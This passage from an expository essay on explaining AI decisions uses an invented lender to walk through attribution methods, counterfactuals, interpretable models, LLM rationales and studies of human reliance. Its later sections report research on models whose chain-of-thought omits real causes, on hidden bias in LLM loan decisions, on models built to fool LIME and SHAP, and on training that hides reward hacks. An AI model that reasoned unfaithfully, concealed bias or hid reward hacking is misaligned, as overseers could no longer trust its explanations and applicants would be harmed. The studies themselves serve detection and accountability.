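where *A* is the set of files that the developer allows as answers. Some programs replace the condition with a penalty and minimise λ(*f*(*x′*) − *t*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*) instead, where *t* is a target risk below 0.50 and λ sets how strongly the search insists on reaching it.

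Suppose *d* counts the factors changed. Removing the debt brings the risk to 0.40, and removing the missed payment brings it to 0.35. Either change alone reverses the refusal at a distance of 1, so the applicant has two equally valid counterfactuals. Removing both factors also works, but at a distance of 2. A program that reports only one counterfactual has to break the tie, perhaps by choosing the one it tried first.

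The set *A* gives the lender a better way to choose. An applicant can pay down debt but cannot undo a payment she missed last year, so a letter to her should allow only the first change. The second might be more useful to a reviewer, because it shows that the refusal depends on the missed payment, and the reviewer should then check whether that payment was recorded correctly. With more realistic inputs, the developer also has to decide whether €200 more income is a smaller change than an extra year in the same job.

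Anyone with access to the model can verify a counterfactual by running the changed file through it, which is an advantage over attributions. But this check doesn't show which counterfactuals the lender left out. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* gives the example of a woman who is refused a loan and learns that she would have been approved with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller loan. The lender deliberately withholds a simpler counterfactual, that the model would have approved her if she were a man. This is also true of the model and, unlike the first counterfactual, would lead to a discrimination claim.

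### Similar past cases

A system can show the reviewer earlier cases that resemble the current one instead of numbers. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) gives *k*-nearest neighbours as the standard example of this approach. The model finds the *k* most similar cases in its records and predicts from their outcomes. The reviewer might see ten past borrowers with high debt and a missed payment, of whom seven defaulted. For this kind of model, the cases are a faithful explanation because the prediction is based only on them.

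When a program fetches similar cases to accompany a different model's recommendation, the program and the model may measure similarity differently, and the model may never have relied on the cases the reviewer sees. Influence functions stay closer to the model by estimating which training cases most affected a given output, but those cases may not seem similar to the reviewer's case.

The lender cannot learn whether refused applicants would have repaid, so its recent records would contain hardly any usable cases with both factors. Usable cases would have to come from before the lender adopted the model, or from applicants whom reviewers approved against the model's recommendation and who may have had unusual strengths.

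### Heat maps on images

For an X-ray or a photograph, the inputs are pixels, and the usual explanation is a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks the areas that mattered most. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the real image. LIME and SHAP can also produce heat maps by hiding whole patches and observing the effect on the output.

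A heat map shows which parts of an image the model's output was sensitive to, but not why. If it highlights a knee joint, the radiologist still does not know whether the output depended on a narrowed gap between the bones, the brightness of the bone or something about the scanner.

The method and the size of the regions strongly affect how closely explanations agree. For photographs, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) found a rank correlation of about 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both worked on patches, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which worked on single pixels. A correlation of 1 would mean an identical order of importance.

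### Disagreement on the same case

Krishna and colleagues also compared six attribution methods on tables of data, including German Credit, a standard set of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features each. They counted how often two methods gave the same top features, in the same order and with the same sign. The methods often disagreed, and they disagreed more on German Credit than on a criminal-justice dataset with seven features. They also tended to disagree more when the model was more complex.

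The researchers interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into conflicting explanations in their own work. One remembered an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and another in which it counted against refusing. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting pairs and asked how they would resolve them, in 86% of responses the practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know.

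Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. In the lender's example, the model is fully known, yet LIME with steep weights gives debt 0.30, and SHAP gives it anything from 0 to 0.30 depending on the baseline. A reviewer looking at two bars cannot tell what the program measured.

A single method can also give conflicting explanations of the same decision, which is harder to excuse than disagreement between methods. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the applicant fixed and reran SHAP with fresh samples of 100 background cases, a common size in SHAP's own tutorials. In one example from the German Credit dataset, the top reasons for a confident refusal were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, and savings, checking account status and credit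 history in the second.

That example was extreme. On German Credit, the leading factor for a given neural network stayed in first place in about 96% to 97% of runs. On a larger credit dataset with 45,000 borrowers, two runs on the same applicant gave different leading factors in 42.9% of comparisons, and a more refined sampling method only reduced this to 32.0%. The researchers think many factors in the larger dataset have almost equal values, so small variations between runs reorder them. Confident predictions did not reliably have stable explanations.

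A lender could make the runs agree by condensing the background data into a few typical cases, but this changes the baseline. Hwang and colleagues found that such explanations agreed with one another but often listed different top factors from explanations computed with the full data. They recommend running the method several times and reporting the spread. Their computation for 9,000 applicants took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each. At that rate, the lender's 1,000 weekly cases would take under three hours per run, so a few reruns seem practical. The lender would still have to decide what to tell a refused applicant whose principal reason changes from run to run, since Regulation B requires her notice to give the factors the lender actually scored.

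### Hidden bias and spurious correlations

Explanations may fail to expose a discriminatory model if its provider wants to conceal the discrimination. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided by race or gender while LIME and SHAP mostly attributed the decisions to harmless inputs, including on German loan data. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) describes defences that reduce the deception, but a lender that buys its model should still not rely on an innocent-looking SHAP chart to rule out discrimination. Comparing the model's refusals and errors across groups is a more direct test and does not depend on the explanation.

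Accidental faults may be more common. A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps prediction in the data at hand but has no real connection with the task. For example, if most customers of one broker defaulted because of a fraud that has since ended, a model may continue to rate that broker's applicants as high risk. Accuracy tests can miss this. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that test data often contain the same false patterns as the training data, so the measured accuracy stays high and overstates how well the model will do elsewhere. Anyone who holds that accuracy is enough would therefore be relying on an inflated figure.

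Explanations would be a good safeguard against spurious correlations if they revealed them to people who did not already suspect them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting such correlations in training data. In one experiment, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all children before puberty, trained a model to estimate bone age, and confirmed that adding the tag to other images changed the model's estimate. They did the same with a striped pattern and a blurred background.

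Heat maps highlighted the tag when the researchers looked at images that contained it, but someone who didn't know about the tag and looked at ordinary images would have had no clear warning. The maps also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag for models that didn't use it. They hardly helped with the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there. Showing the most influential training cases helped only people who knew what to look for. In an accompanying study with 200 participants, none of the explanations led participants who hadn't been warned to conclusively reject the faulty models.

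*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges this result. It proposes a different way to measure detection and argues that some explanations may work for unknown faults. More recent research has mostly tried to replace the inspection of single heat maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that inspection relies on faults being visible, but models can infer a patient's sex from a chest X-ray in ways that people cannot see. It proposes a statistical audit of many maps together. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace a prediction to specific regions of specific training images, and report that this exposes some shortcuts that ordinary heat maps miss.

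*Feature salience* (2026) argues that heat maps respond to how salient a feature is, whether or not it is informative for the task. This calls into question the success story that made heat maps popular as explanations. In 2019 researchers saw a photographer's watermark light up in a heat map for a model that distinguished horses from cars, and then found that the watermark occurred mainly with one of the two classes. Many people concluded that heat maps pick out informative features. If the paper is right, the watermark might have lit up even if it had been useless to the model, and the discovery came from checking where the watermark occurred.

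These experiments mostly concern images, whereas a lender's inputs have names. A reviewer who sees "broker" at the top of a list can at least question it. To recognize that the correlation is false, she would still need knowledge about the world that no attribution contains.

### Theorems on the limits of attribution

Some of these failures would persist even with unlimited computing power. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and which treat separate effects separately. It examines whether someone who sees only a factor's attribution can tell how the model would respond to a change in that factor, for instance whether a higher income would raise or lower the risk.

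For a sufficiently flexible class of models, such as ordinary neural networks, it has been proved that an attribution is not guaranteed to do better than guessing at how the model behaves near the applicant. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, some model in the class has both, because the attribution also depends on what the model does far away, near the baseline, which is irrelevant to the applicant's question. Two models can therefore give an applicant the same number for income, although a raise would help her under one and harm her under the other. The zero for debt in the lender's example is a small instance of the same problem.

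A guarantee has to cover the worst model in the class, and attributions might work better on real models, so the researchers also trained neural networks on real data. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing at identifying which direction of change would help and which features the model was sensitive to. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method did much better than chance on images. The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose attributions reveal the direction of each effect.

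Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. A reviewer who wonders whether the refusal depends on a doubtful debt figure could change the figure and immediately see the new risk. The result would show exactly how the model responds to that change, but she would have to know which figure to doubt.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a different limit, for inputs that move together. Income and the ratio of debt to income, for example, overlap so much that a model can rely on either. Two training runs on the same data may produce equally accurate models, one relying more on income and the other on the ratio. A ranking that puts one factor ahead of the other and stays the same for both models must misdescribe one of them. So no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable under retraining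 and free of ties all at once. The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a language for verifying mathematics, and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

The proposed remedy is to average the attributions of at least 25 separately trained models, which makes reversals rare but leaves interchangeable factors tied. This seems of limited use to a lender that makes its decisions with one model. Its reviewers and applicants need to know about that model, and the average would mostly describe models the lender never used. The theorem still matters to a lender that retrains often, because two applicants with identical files could receive different principal reasons in March and April, each accurate at the time.

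### Models simple enough to read

A deployer can avoid most of these problems if its model needs no second program to explain it. The lender's tiny model fits on one line:

risk = 0.20 + 0.15 (high debt) + 0.20 (missed payment) + 0.15 (both)

A reviewer can see the interaction that SHAP divided between the two bars, and can work out either counterfactual in her head. With more inputs, a developer might use a short decision tree or a generalised additive model, which has the form

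*f*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + *f*₃(*x*₃, *x*₄) + …

Each term depends on one or two inputs, so the developer can draw it as a curve or a contour map. A reviewer could look up how much a debt of €12,000 adds to the risk and judge whether that is reasonable.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that society should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She warns that trying to explain black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. Later experiments have strengthened this argument, and even Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and doubts that any high-stakes decision requires a black box. It notes that the field developed around low-stakes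 tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, and that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

The usual reply to Rudin is that some tasks need complex models. Nobody has a short formula that turns the pixels of a scan into a diagnosis. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models lose accuracy when the effect of one input depends on many others, though they remain competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones. It also reports that boosted decision trees, which combine many trees and are harder to read than a single one, generally beat deep neural networks on tables. Rudin's case for interpretable models is therefore much stronger for a lender, whose data come in tables, than for a hospital that reads scans.

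There is no single figure for how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 real datasets. When the task was to predict a quantity, an advanced kind of additive model and a method that searches for short formulas reliably ranked near the top. The ranking was less dependable when the task was to sort cases into classes, such as approving or refusing a loan. Methods that required very compact models also took significantly longer to train. A lender would have to build a readable model on its own data and measure the difference in accuracy.

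It should also check whether people can read the result. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, observes that the curves and contour maps of standard additive models can be so jagged that practitioners cannot interpret them or compare them with what they know. Koike restricts every two-input term to a simple smooth shape. On six benchmarks, the restricted models performed as well as standard additive models and nearly as well as more complex ones with unrestricted pairs. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that additive models with similar accuracy can show quite different patterns. A readable curve for debt can therefore be faithful to its model and still mislead a reviewer who takes it as a fact about borrowers.

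The invented lender's choice depends on which model leads to more right decisions. Suppose a readable model were right 840 times in 1,000 instead of 850. By that measure, it would be worth having only if the two reviewers made over ten more net corrections a week with it than with the black box and its explanations.

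## Explanations written by language models

A reviewer can read a paragraph of plain English immediately, whereas she has to learn what an attribution measures before she can use it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can easily produce plain-English explanations. A deployer can use a language model to assess a loan application and make the recommendation, or to describe the output of a separate scoring model. The explanation will be fluent in both cases, but whether it reflects the cause of the recommendation depends on how the language model produced it.

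### What ties the text to the recommendation

A language model writes text in small pieces, each of which depends on the text before it. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers (called chain of thought), the reasoning can influence the answer. But the model can also draw directly on the original application in its prompt. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats this direct route from the prompt to the answer as the sign of unfaithful reasoning.

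The paper defines three testable properties of reasoning. Reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. Suppose a model writes that an applicant's debts take up 45% of her income and then recommends refusal. If someone edits the figure to 20% and the model still recommends refusal, the figure wasn't necessary. If the edit reverses the recommendation, the figure was necessary, but the reasoning is still incomplete if her name also affected the recommendation.

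*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses a similar test, inserting errors into the reasoning to see whether the rest of the text follows them. It links the influence of the reasoning to the difficulty of the task. A model might be able to decide a routine loan file without any written reasoning, in which case the paragraph on the reviewer's screen could have had little effect on the decision.

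A rationale written after the answer is less closely tied to it, because the rationale cannot have caused the answer. It may still name the real factors, but there is no guarantee that it does. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, relied on this when they prepared an experiment. For each of 12 factual questions, they asked ChatGPT why the correct answer was correct, and then why the incorrect answer was correct. Both requests produced usable paragraphs that needed only minor edits. A lender that asks a model to explain a refusal it has already issued is asking for much the same thing.

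When a language model summarizes computed attributions, its text is connected to the scoring model through SHAP or a counterfactual search, which has already queried that model. The language model only has to put the results into words, and anyone with the numbers can check the sentences against them. However, the text has every weakness of the numbers, and the language model can add errors of its own. For example, it can easily change "Debt added 0.225 compared with applicants who have neither factor" to "the main problem was debt", which drops the comparison and may be false.

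Letting the reviewer ask a language model questions doesn't by itself connect its explanations to the scoring model. Suppose the reviewer asks what would happen if the applicant owed €5,000 less. If the program runs the changed file through the scoring model, the reply shows how that model would score it. But if the language model composes a reply from the conversation alone, the reply is just another after-the-fact rationale. The two replies can look identical to the reviewer.

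### What written reasoning leaves out

Researchers can measure how often a model's reasoning omits a cause of its answer by introducing the cause themselves. They add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B, and select the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Complete reasoning would mention the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites an earlier study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

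Young then tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model, so a deployer can't assume that a figure for one model holds for another. The rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for hints that pointed to the model's own supposed earlier answer. The measurement is also uncertain, because the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points when Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways.

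Many products make the omissions worse by hiding the reasoning and showing the user only a final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 responses that had followed a misleading hint. Words related to the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of them, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, produced 819 hint-following answers with no hint-related words, although 93.0% of its reasoning contained them. These percentages are rough because a search for words such as "source" or "pattern" can match by coincidence and miss paraphrases. Still, a reviewer who sees only the final answer probably misses much of what the reasoning would have revealed.

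Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, studied a situation much closer to the lender's. They had seven language models approve or reject 2,500 synthetic loan applications. For each factor they suspected of influencing the decisions, another language model wrote two versions of an application meant to differ only in that factor. They counted a factor as unmentioned if it significantly shifted decisions and, when the two versions led to different decisions, the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of responses.

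Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants with a majority religion, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the rejection described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, while the approval said her creditworthiness outweighed it. A real reviewer would see only one version of each application, with a plausible explanation about debt, and so couldn't notice the inconsistency. Two other models favoured applications written in a formal tone by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

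Some of the rewritten applications may have differed in more than the intended factor, although the researchers discarded 42% of their candidate factors to prevent this. To check the method, they instructed a model to secretly favour certain applicants, and the method caught 85% of those biases. Newer models may behave differently, but a deployer can run the same kind of test on whichever model it uses.

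Training can make written reasoning less revealing. In a small Google training run that put direct pressure on the reasoning, the share of the model's reward hacks (shortcuts to a high score) that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to the Gemini 4 Argon safety card, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

### A trial with radiologists

Unfaithful reasoning could still help a professional make better decisions. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. The cases came from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and each had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists could take as long as they wanted and typed in a diagnosis rather than choosing from a list.

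The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without assistance. The others received advice from GPT-4, some of it wrong, in one of three formats. A bare answer gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list gave five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and a step-by-step format gave the reasoning that led to a single diagnosis.

| Format | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no assistance | Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
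|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| List of five | 30 | 65% (first item), 80% (any item) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning also beat the answer alone by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The trial is weaker evidence for this conclusion than the headline figures suggest.

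Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. It got 16 of the 20 cases right when it did so and 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. One more correct diagnosis could raise a group's accuracy by up to five points, so better advice, rather than the explanations, might account for much of the 7.2-point difference.

The researchers checked this in two ways, with different results. In a regression that controlled for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still did better than the bare answer (P = 0.016). They also looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the bare answer, but the effect of the reasoning was no longer significant.

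Spitzer and colleagues point out that the restriction removes cases where assistance made a larger difference. Accuracy that high also suggests that GPT-4 was right in most of the remaining cases, so the reasoning would have had few errors to expose. The restricted result therefore doesn't show that the reasoning was useless. But with 20 cases and about two dozen radiologists per group, the trial can't cleanly separate the effect of the text from the effect of better advice.

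The figures on wrong advice are a more serious problem for the claim about catching errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice about equally often with step-by-step reasoning and with the bare answer. The two groups differed most clearly when the diagnosis was right and the explanation was wrong, with radiologists following the advice 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 81.2% with the bare answer. If they had been checking the reasoning carefully, its errors should have made them more hesitant. In the lender's terms, the reasoning seems to have reduced *d*, the right recommendations that reviewers overturn, without much increasing *c*, the wrong ones that they correct.

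GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists. Someone who thinks accuracy is enough would care more about this than about the format. The trial used a version of GPT-4 from February 2024, which is far behind current models. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes on these cases, but the trial doesn't show whether radiologists would find the remaining mistakes easier or harder to spot.

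### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues used their prepared paragraphs in an experiment with 308 US adults. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional language model, "Theta", which was right on half of them. They varied whether Theta's response included an explanation and whether it included links to sources, and gave no feedback on the answers.

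Without sources, an explanation raised agreement with Theta's right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, but also raised agreement with its wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. (Agreement with wrong answers started out higher because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.) Sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%. With both, agreement was 79.9% for right answers and 76.9% for wrong ones, so adding an explanation undid most of the protection that the sources gave against wrong answers.

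How useful explanations look depends partly on how often the system is right. If people reacted the same way to a system that was right 85% of the time, like the lender's model, they would decide correctly about 69% of the time with explanations, 67% with sources and 60% with neither. They would do better with explanations than with sources because agreeing would usually be correct. But someone who always agreed would be right 85% of the time. An explanation that only makes people agree more cannot make them more accurate than the system, so it gives the deployer no reason to employ a reviewer.

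Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its figures were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of the answers that came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions arose by accident in three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

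Sources helped mainly those who opened them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong and had given sources, participants who opened one got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Those who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with. Participants also spent longer on a question when they opened a source, 2.1 minutes rather than 1.1. A loan reviewer's equivalent would be a link from each claim in the rationale to the relevant line of a payslip or bank statement, which she could check faster than a web page.

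### Conversations about a computed model

A reviewer who can ask questions might get what she needs without reading everything else. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who each judged ten loan applications. Participants first decided alone. They then saw the recommendation of a model that was right 70% of the time, and they could change their decision.

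One group got no explanation. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of computed explanation, including SHAP, counterfactuals and a tool for testing changes to the application. Two groups got the same explanations through a scripted chat, which steered one of them towards the factors its members had considered important. The last group could type any question to a GPT-4 chatbot, which ran the explanation methods and put the results into words.

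| Interface | Right decisions | Agreed with the model | Kept their own right decision when the model was wrong | Average minutes in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62% | 74% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 29% | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 89% | 23% | 52 |
| Scripted chat with steering | 64% | 85% | 26% | 45 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 89% | 11% | 62 |

The differences in how often the groups decided correctly were not statistically significant, and every group did worse than the model alone. All the explanations made people more likely to abandon a correct decision for a wrong recommendation, and the GPT-4 chatbot did so significantly more than the dashboard. Its users were also the worst at identifying which inputs had most affected the model's output, even though the chatbot could compute this for them. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth,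 in which people believe they understand something better than they do.

The participants were recruits from an online platform rather than loan officers, and most knew nothing about machine learning. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group after registering their study plan. But the experiment is a useful warning for a deployer that hopes to make computed explanations safer by making them more pleasant to use. Chatbot users also spent 40 minutes longer in the study than people without explanations, or about four more minutes per application. The invented lender's reviewers have only three minutes for each case.

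### What a reviewer can infer from a fluent rationale

A reviewer can treat a rationale as a list of claims about the applicant and check them. If the rationale gives the applicant's monthly income as €1,900 but the payslips show €2,900, the reviewer has good reason to doubt the recommendation. This check works even if the rationale is unfaithful to how the model reached its recommendation, because it concerns only the applicant's circumstances. A contradiction within the rationale is also a reason for doubt. But passing these checks is only weak evidence that the recommendation is right, since a language model can often write a plausible case for either decision.

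The reviewer should infer even less about what caused the recommendation. The lender should investigate if the reasoning gives an applicant's religion as grounds for refusal. But religion may also have changed the recommendation without appearing in the reasoning, and even careful reading would not reveal this. To detect it, the lender would have to run paired applications through the model, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, and look for a pattern across many cases.

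The lender should be equally careful about copying a rationale into a refusal letter. EU law and Regulation B require explanations to match how the decision was made, and a language model's own account may be inaccurate even if it reads well. A lender with a separate scoring model can reduce this risk by having a language model phrase a computed counterfactual for the applicant, then checking the sentence against the scoring model before sending it.

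## Whether explanations help overseers correct errors

A reviewer with an explanation, whether a program computed it or a language model wrote it, will overturn some right recommendations along with the wrong ones. The number of errors she catches therefore doesn't settle whether her review is worth having. Suppose a model is right with probability *a*, and the reviewers correct a share *c* of its wrong recommendations but overturn a share *w* of its right ones. (In the lender's first example *c* was a number of cases. From here on it is a share.) The accuracy of the final decisions is

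*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The first term covers the right recommendations that survive the review, and the second covers the wrong ones that the reviewers put right. The total is greater than *a* only if

*c* / *w* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

For the invented lender, whose model is right 85% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.85 / 0.15, or 5.67, so its reviewers have to be nearly six times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. If they correct 60% of the errors and overturn 10% of the right answers, they fix 90 cases a week and spoil 85, which gives 855 right decisions. If they correct only 40% of the errors, they fix 60 cases and still spoil 85, which gives 825 right decisions, fewer than the 850 the lender would get by following the model every time.

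The required ratio climbs steeply as models improve. Here are the same reviewers, with *c* at 60% and *w* at 10%, working with four different models:

| Model's accuracy | Ratio *c* / *w* needed | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.33 | 81.0% |
| 85% | 5.67 | 85.5% |
| 95% | 19 | 88.5% |
| 99% | 99 | 89.7% |

Explanations add eleven points to the weakest model and take more than nine from the strongest. Researchers who find a benefit with a mediocre model may therefore find a loss with a good one.

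Real reviewers would not keep the same *c* and *w* for every model. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, recounts a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters whose system was right 85% of the time did worse, spent less time and clicked less than those whose system was right 75% of the time. Buijsman uses cases like this to argue that model accuracy alone is not enough, since it is not the same as the accuracy of the decisions people make with the model. That seems right, but someone who thinks an accurate model is enough could reply that the recruiters were the problem, and Buijsman concedes that current explanations typically fail to produce appropriate reliance.

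An explanation can change both shares at once, which makes its effect easy to misread. Suppose the lender adds explanations that make its reviewers more willing to agree with the model, so that *c* drops from 60% to 40% and *w* from 10% to 4%. Each week, the lender now makes 876 right decisions instead of 855, but its reviewers miss 90 of the model's errors instead of 60. A lender that employs reviewers to protect applicants from the model's mistakes would have to look at both numbers.

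### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers measure these effects in several ways, and the results are hard to compare across studies. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and sorted their measures into three groups.

In the oldest group, the rate of over-reliance is 1 − *c* in the formula, and the rate of under-reliance is *w*. Thirteen of the 22 experiments measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance. Over-reliance alone can't show whether review is worthwhile, because a reviewer who rejects everything never over-relies.

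Schemmer and colleagues introduced a second approach in 2023, in which people decide alone, see the recommendation, and then decide again. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person started out right and the recommendation was wrong. It is the share of those cases in which she kept her answer. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where she started out wrong and the recommendation was right, and is the share in which she switched. These measures separate what a reviewer knows from how she reacts to the system:

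*c* ≈ (share of wrong recommendations on which she would be right alone) × RSR

*w* ≈ (share of right recommendations on which she would be wrong alone) × (1 − RAIR)

The approximation leaves out people who first agree with a recommendation and then abandon it, but this is rare. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports it in 0.68% of cases.

Two lenders could both have a *c* of 40% for different reasons. At the first, the reviewers would be right alone on only 60 of the 150 wrong recommendations, and they keep their answer every time. Their RSR is 100%, but they still correct too few errors if they also overturn 10% of the right recommendations. Their *c* would rise only if something helped them recognise more errors. At the second, the reviewers would be right alone on 120 of the 150, but half the time they switch to the system's wrong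 answer. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, explanations made this second problem worse.

The third group comes from Cabitza and colleagues, and only two of the 22 experiments used it. It classifies the system's influence on people as beneficial or harmful, and it also classifies the cases where the person and the system agreed from the start.

The second and third approaches require people to make a first decision without the recommendation. Most of the experiments collected one, but the lender's reviewers see the file and the recommendation together, so the lender could not calculate RSR or RAIR without changing the process. Raees and Papangelis list explanations based on features or examples among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance, though 20 of the 22 experiments used novices.

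### What the pooled experiments found

The largest body of evidence, now somewhat old, comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had to report how well people did alone, how well the system did alone, and how well they did together. The paper put the results on a common scale, Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

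Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with a system did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the system alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). This shortfall was slightly larger in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as a loan reviewer does. Showing participants an explanation made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might put less effort into explanations and more into other questions, such as how to divide a task between the person and the system.

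The result did depend on whether people or the system was better to begin with. When people alone beat the system, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the system alone beat people, the combination did worse than the system (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks, each with a system that was 73% accurate. People alone detected fake hotel reviews with only 55% accuracy, and with the system they reached 69%, which was worse than the system alone. People alone classified images of birds with 81% accuracy, and with the system they reached 90%. For people to improve on a system that is right 73% of the time, *c* / *w* has to exceed 2.7, which it did for the bird images but not for the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

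This finding is bad news for a lender whose model is better than its reviewers, but it is weaker evidence about explanations. A difference that isn't statistically significant may still exist. The experiments also varied widely in their tasks, participants and systems, so some explanations may have helped while others did harm, leaving an average effect near zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of an explanation depends on things like the type of AI, but they had too few experiments to check. They also pooled experiments with and without outcome feedback, which a later re-analysis separates. The result counts against the idea that adding an explanation of any kind generally improves decisions, though a particular explanation may still improve a particular decision.

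### Experiments with clinicians

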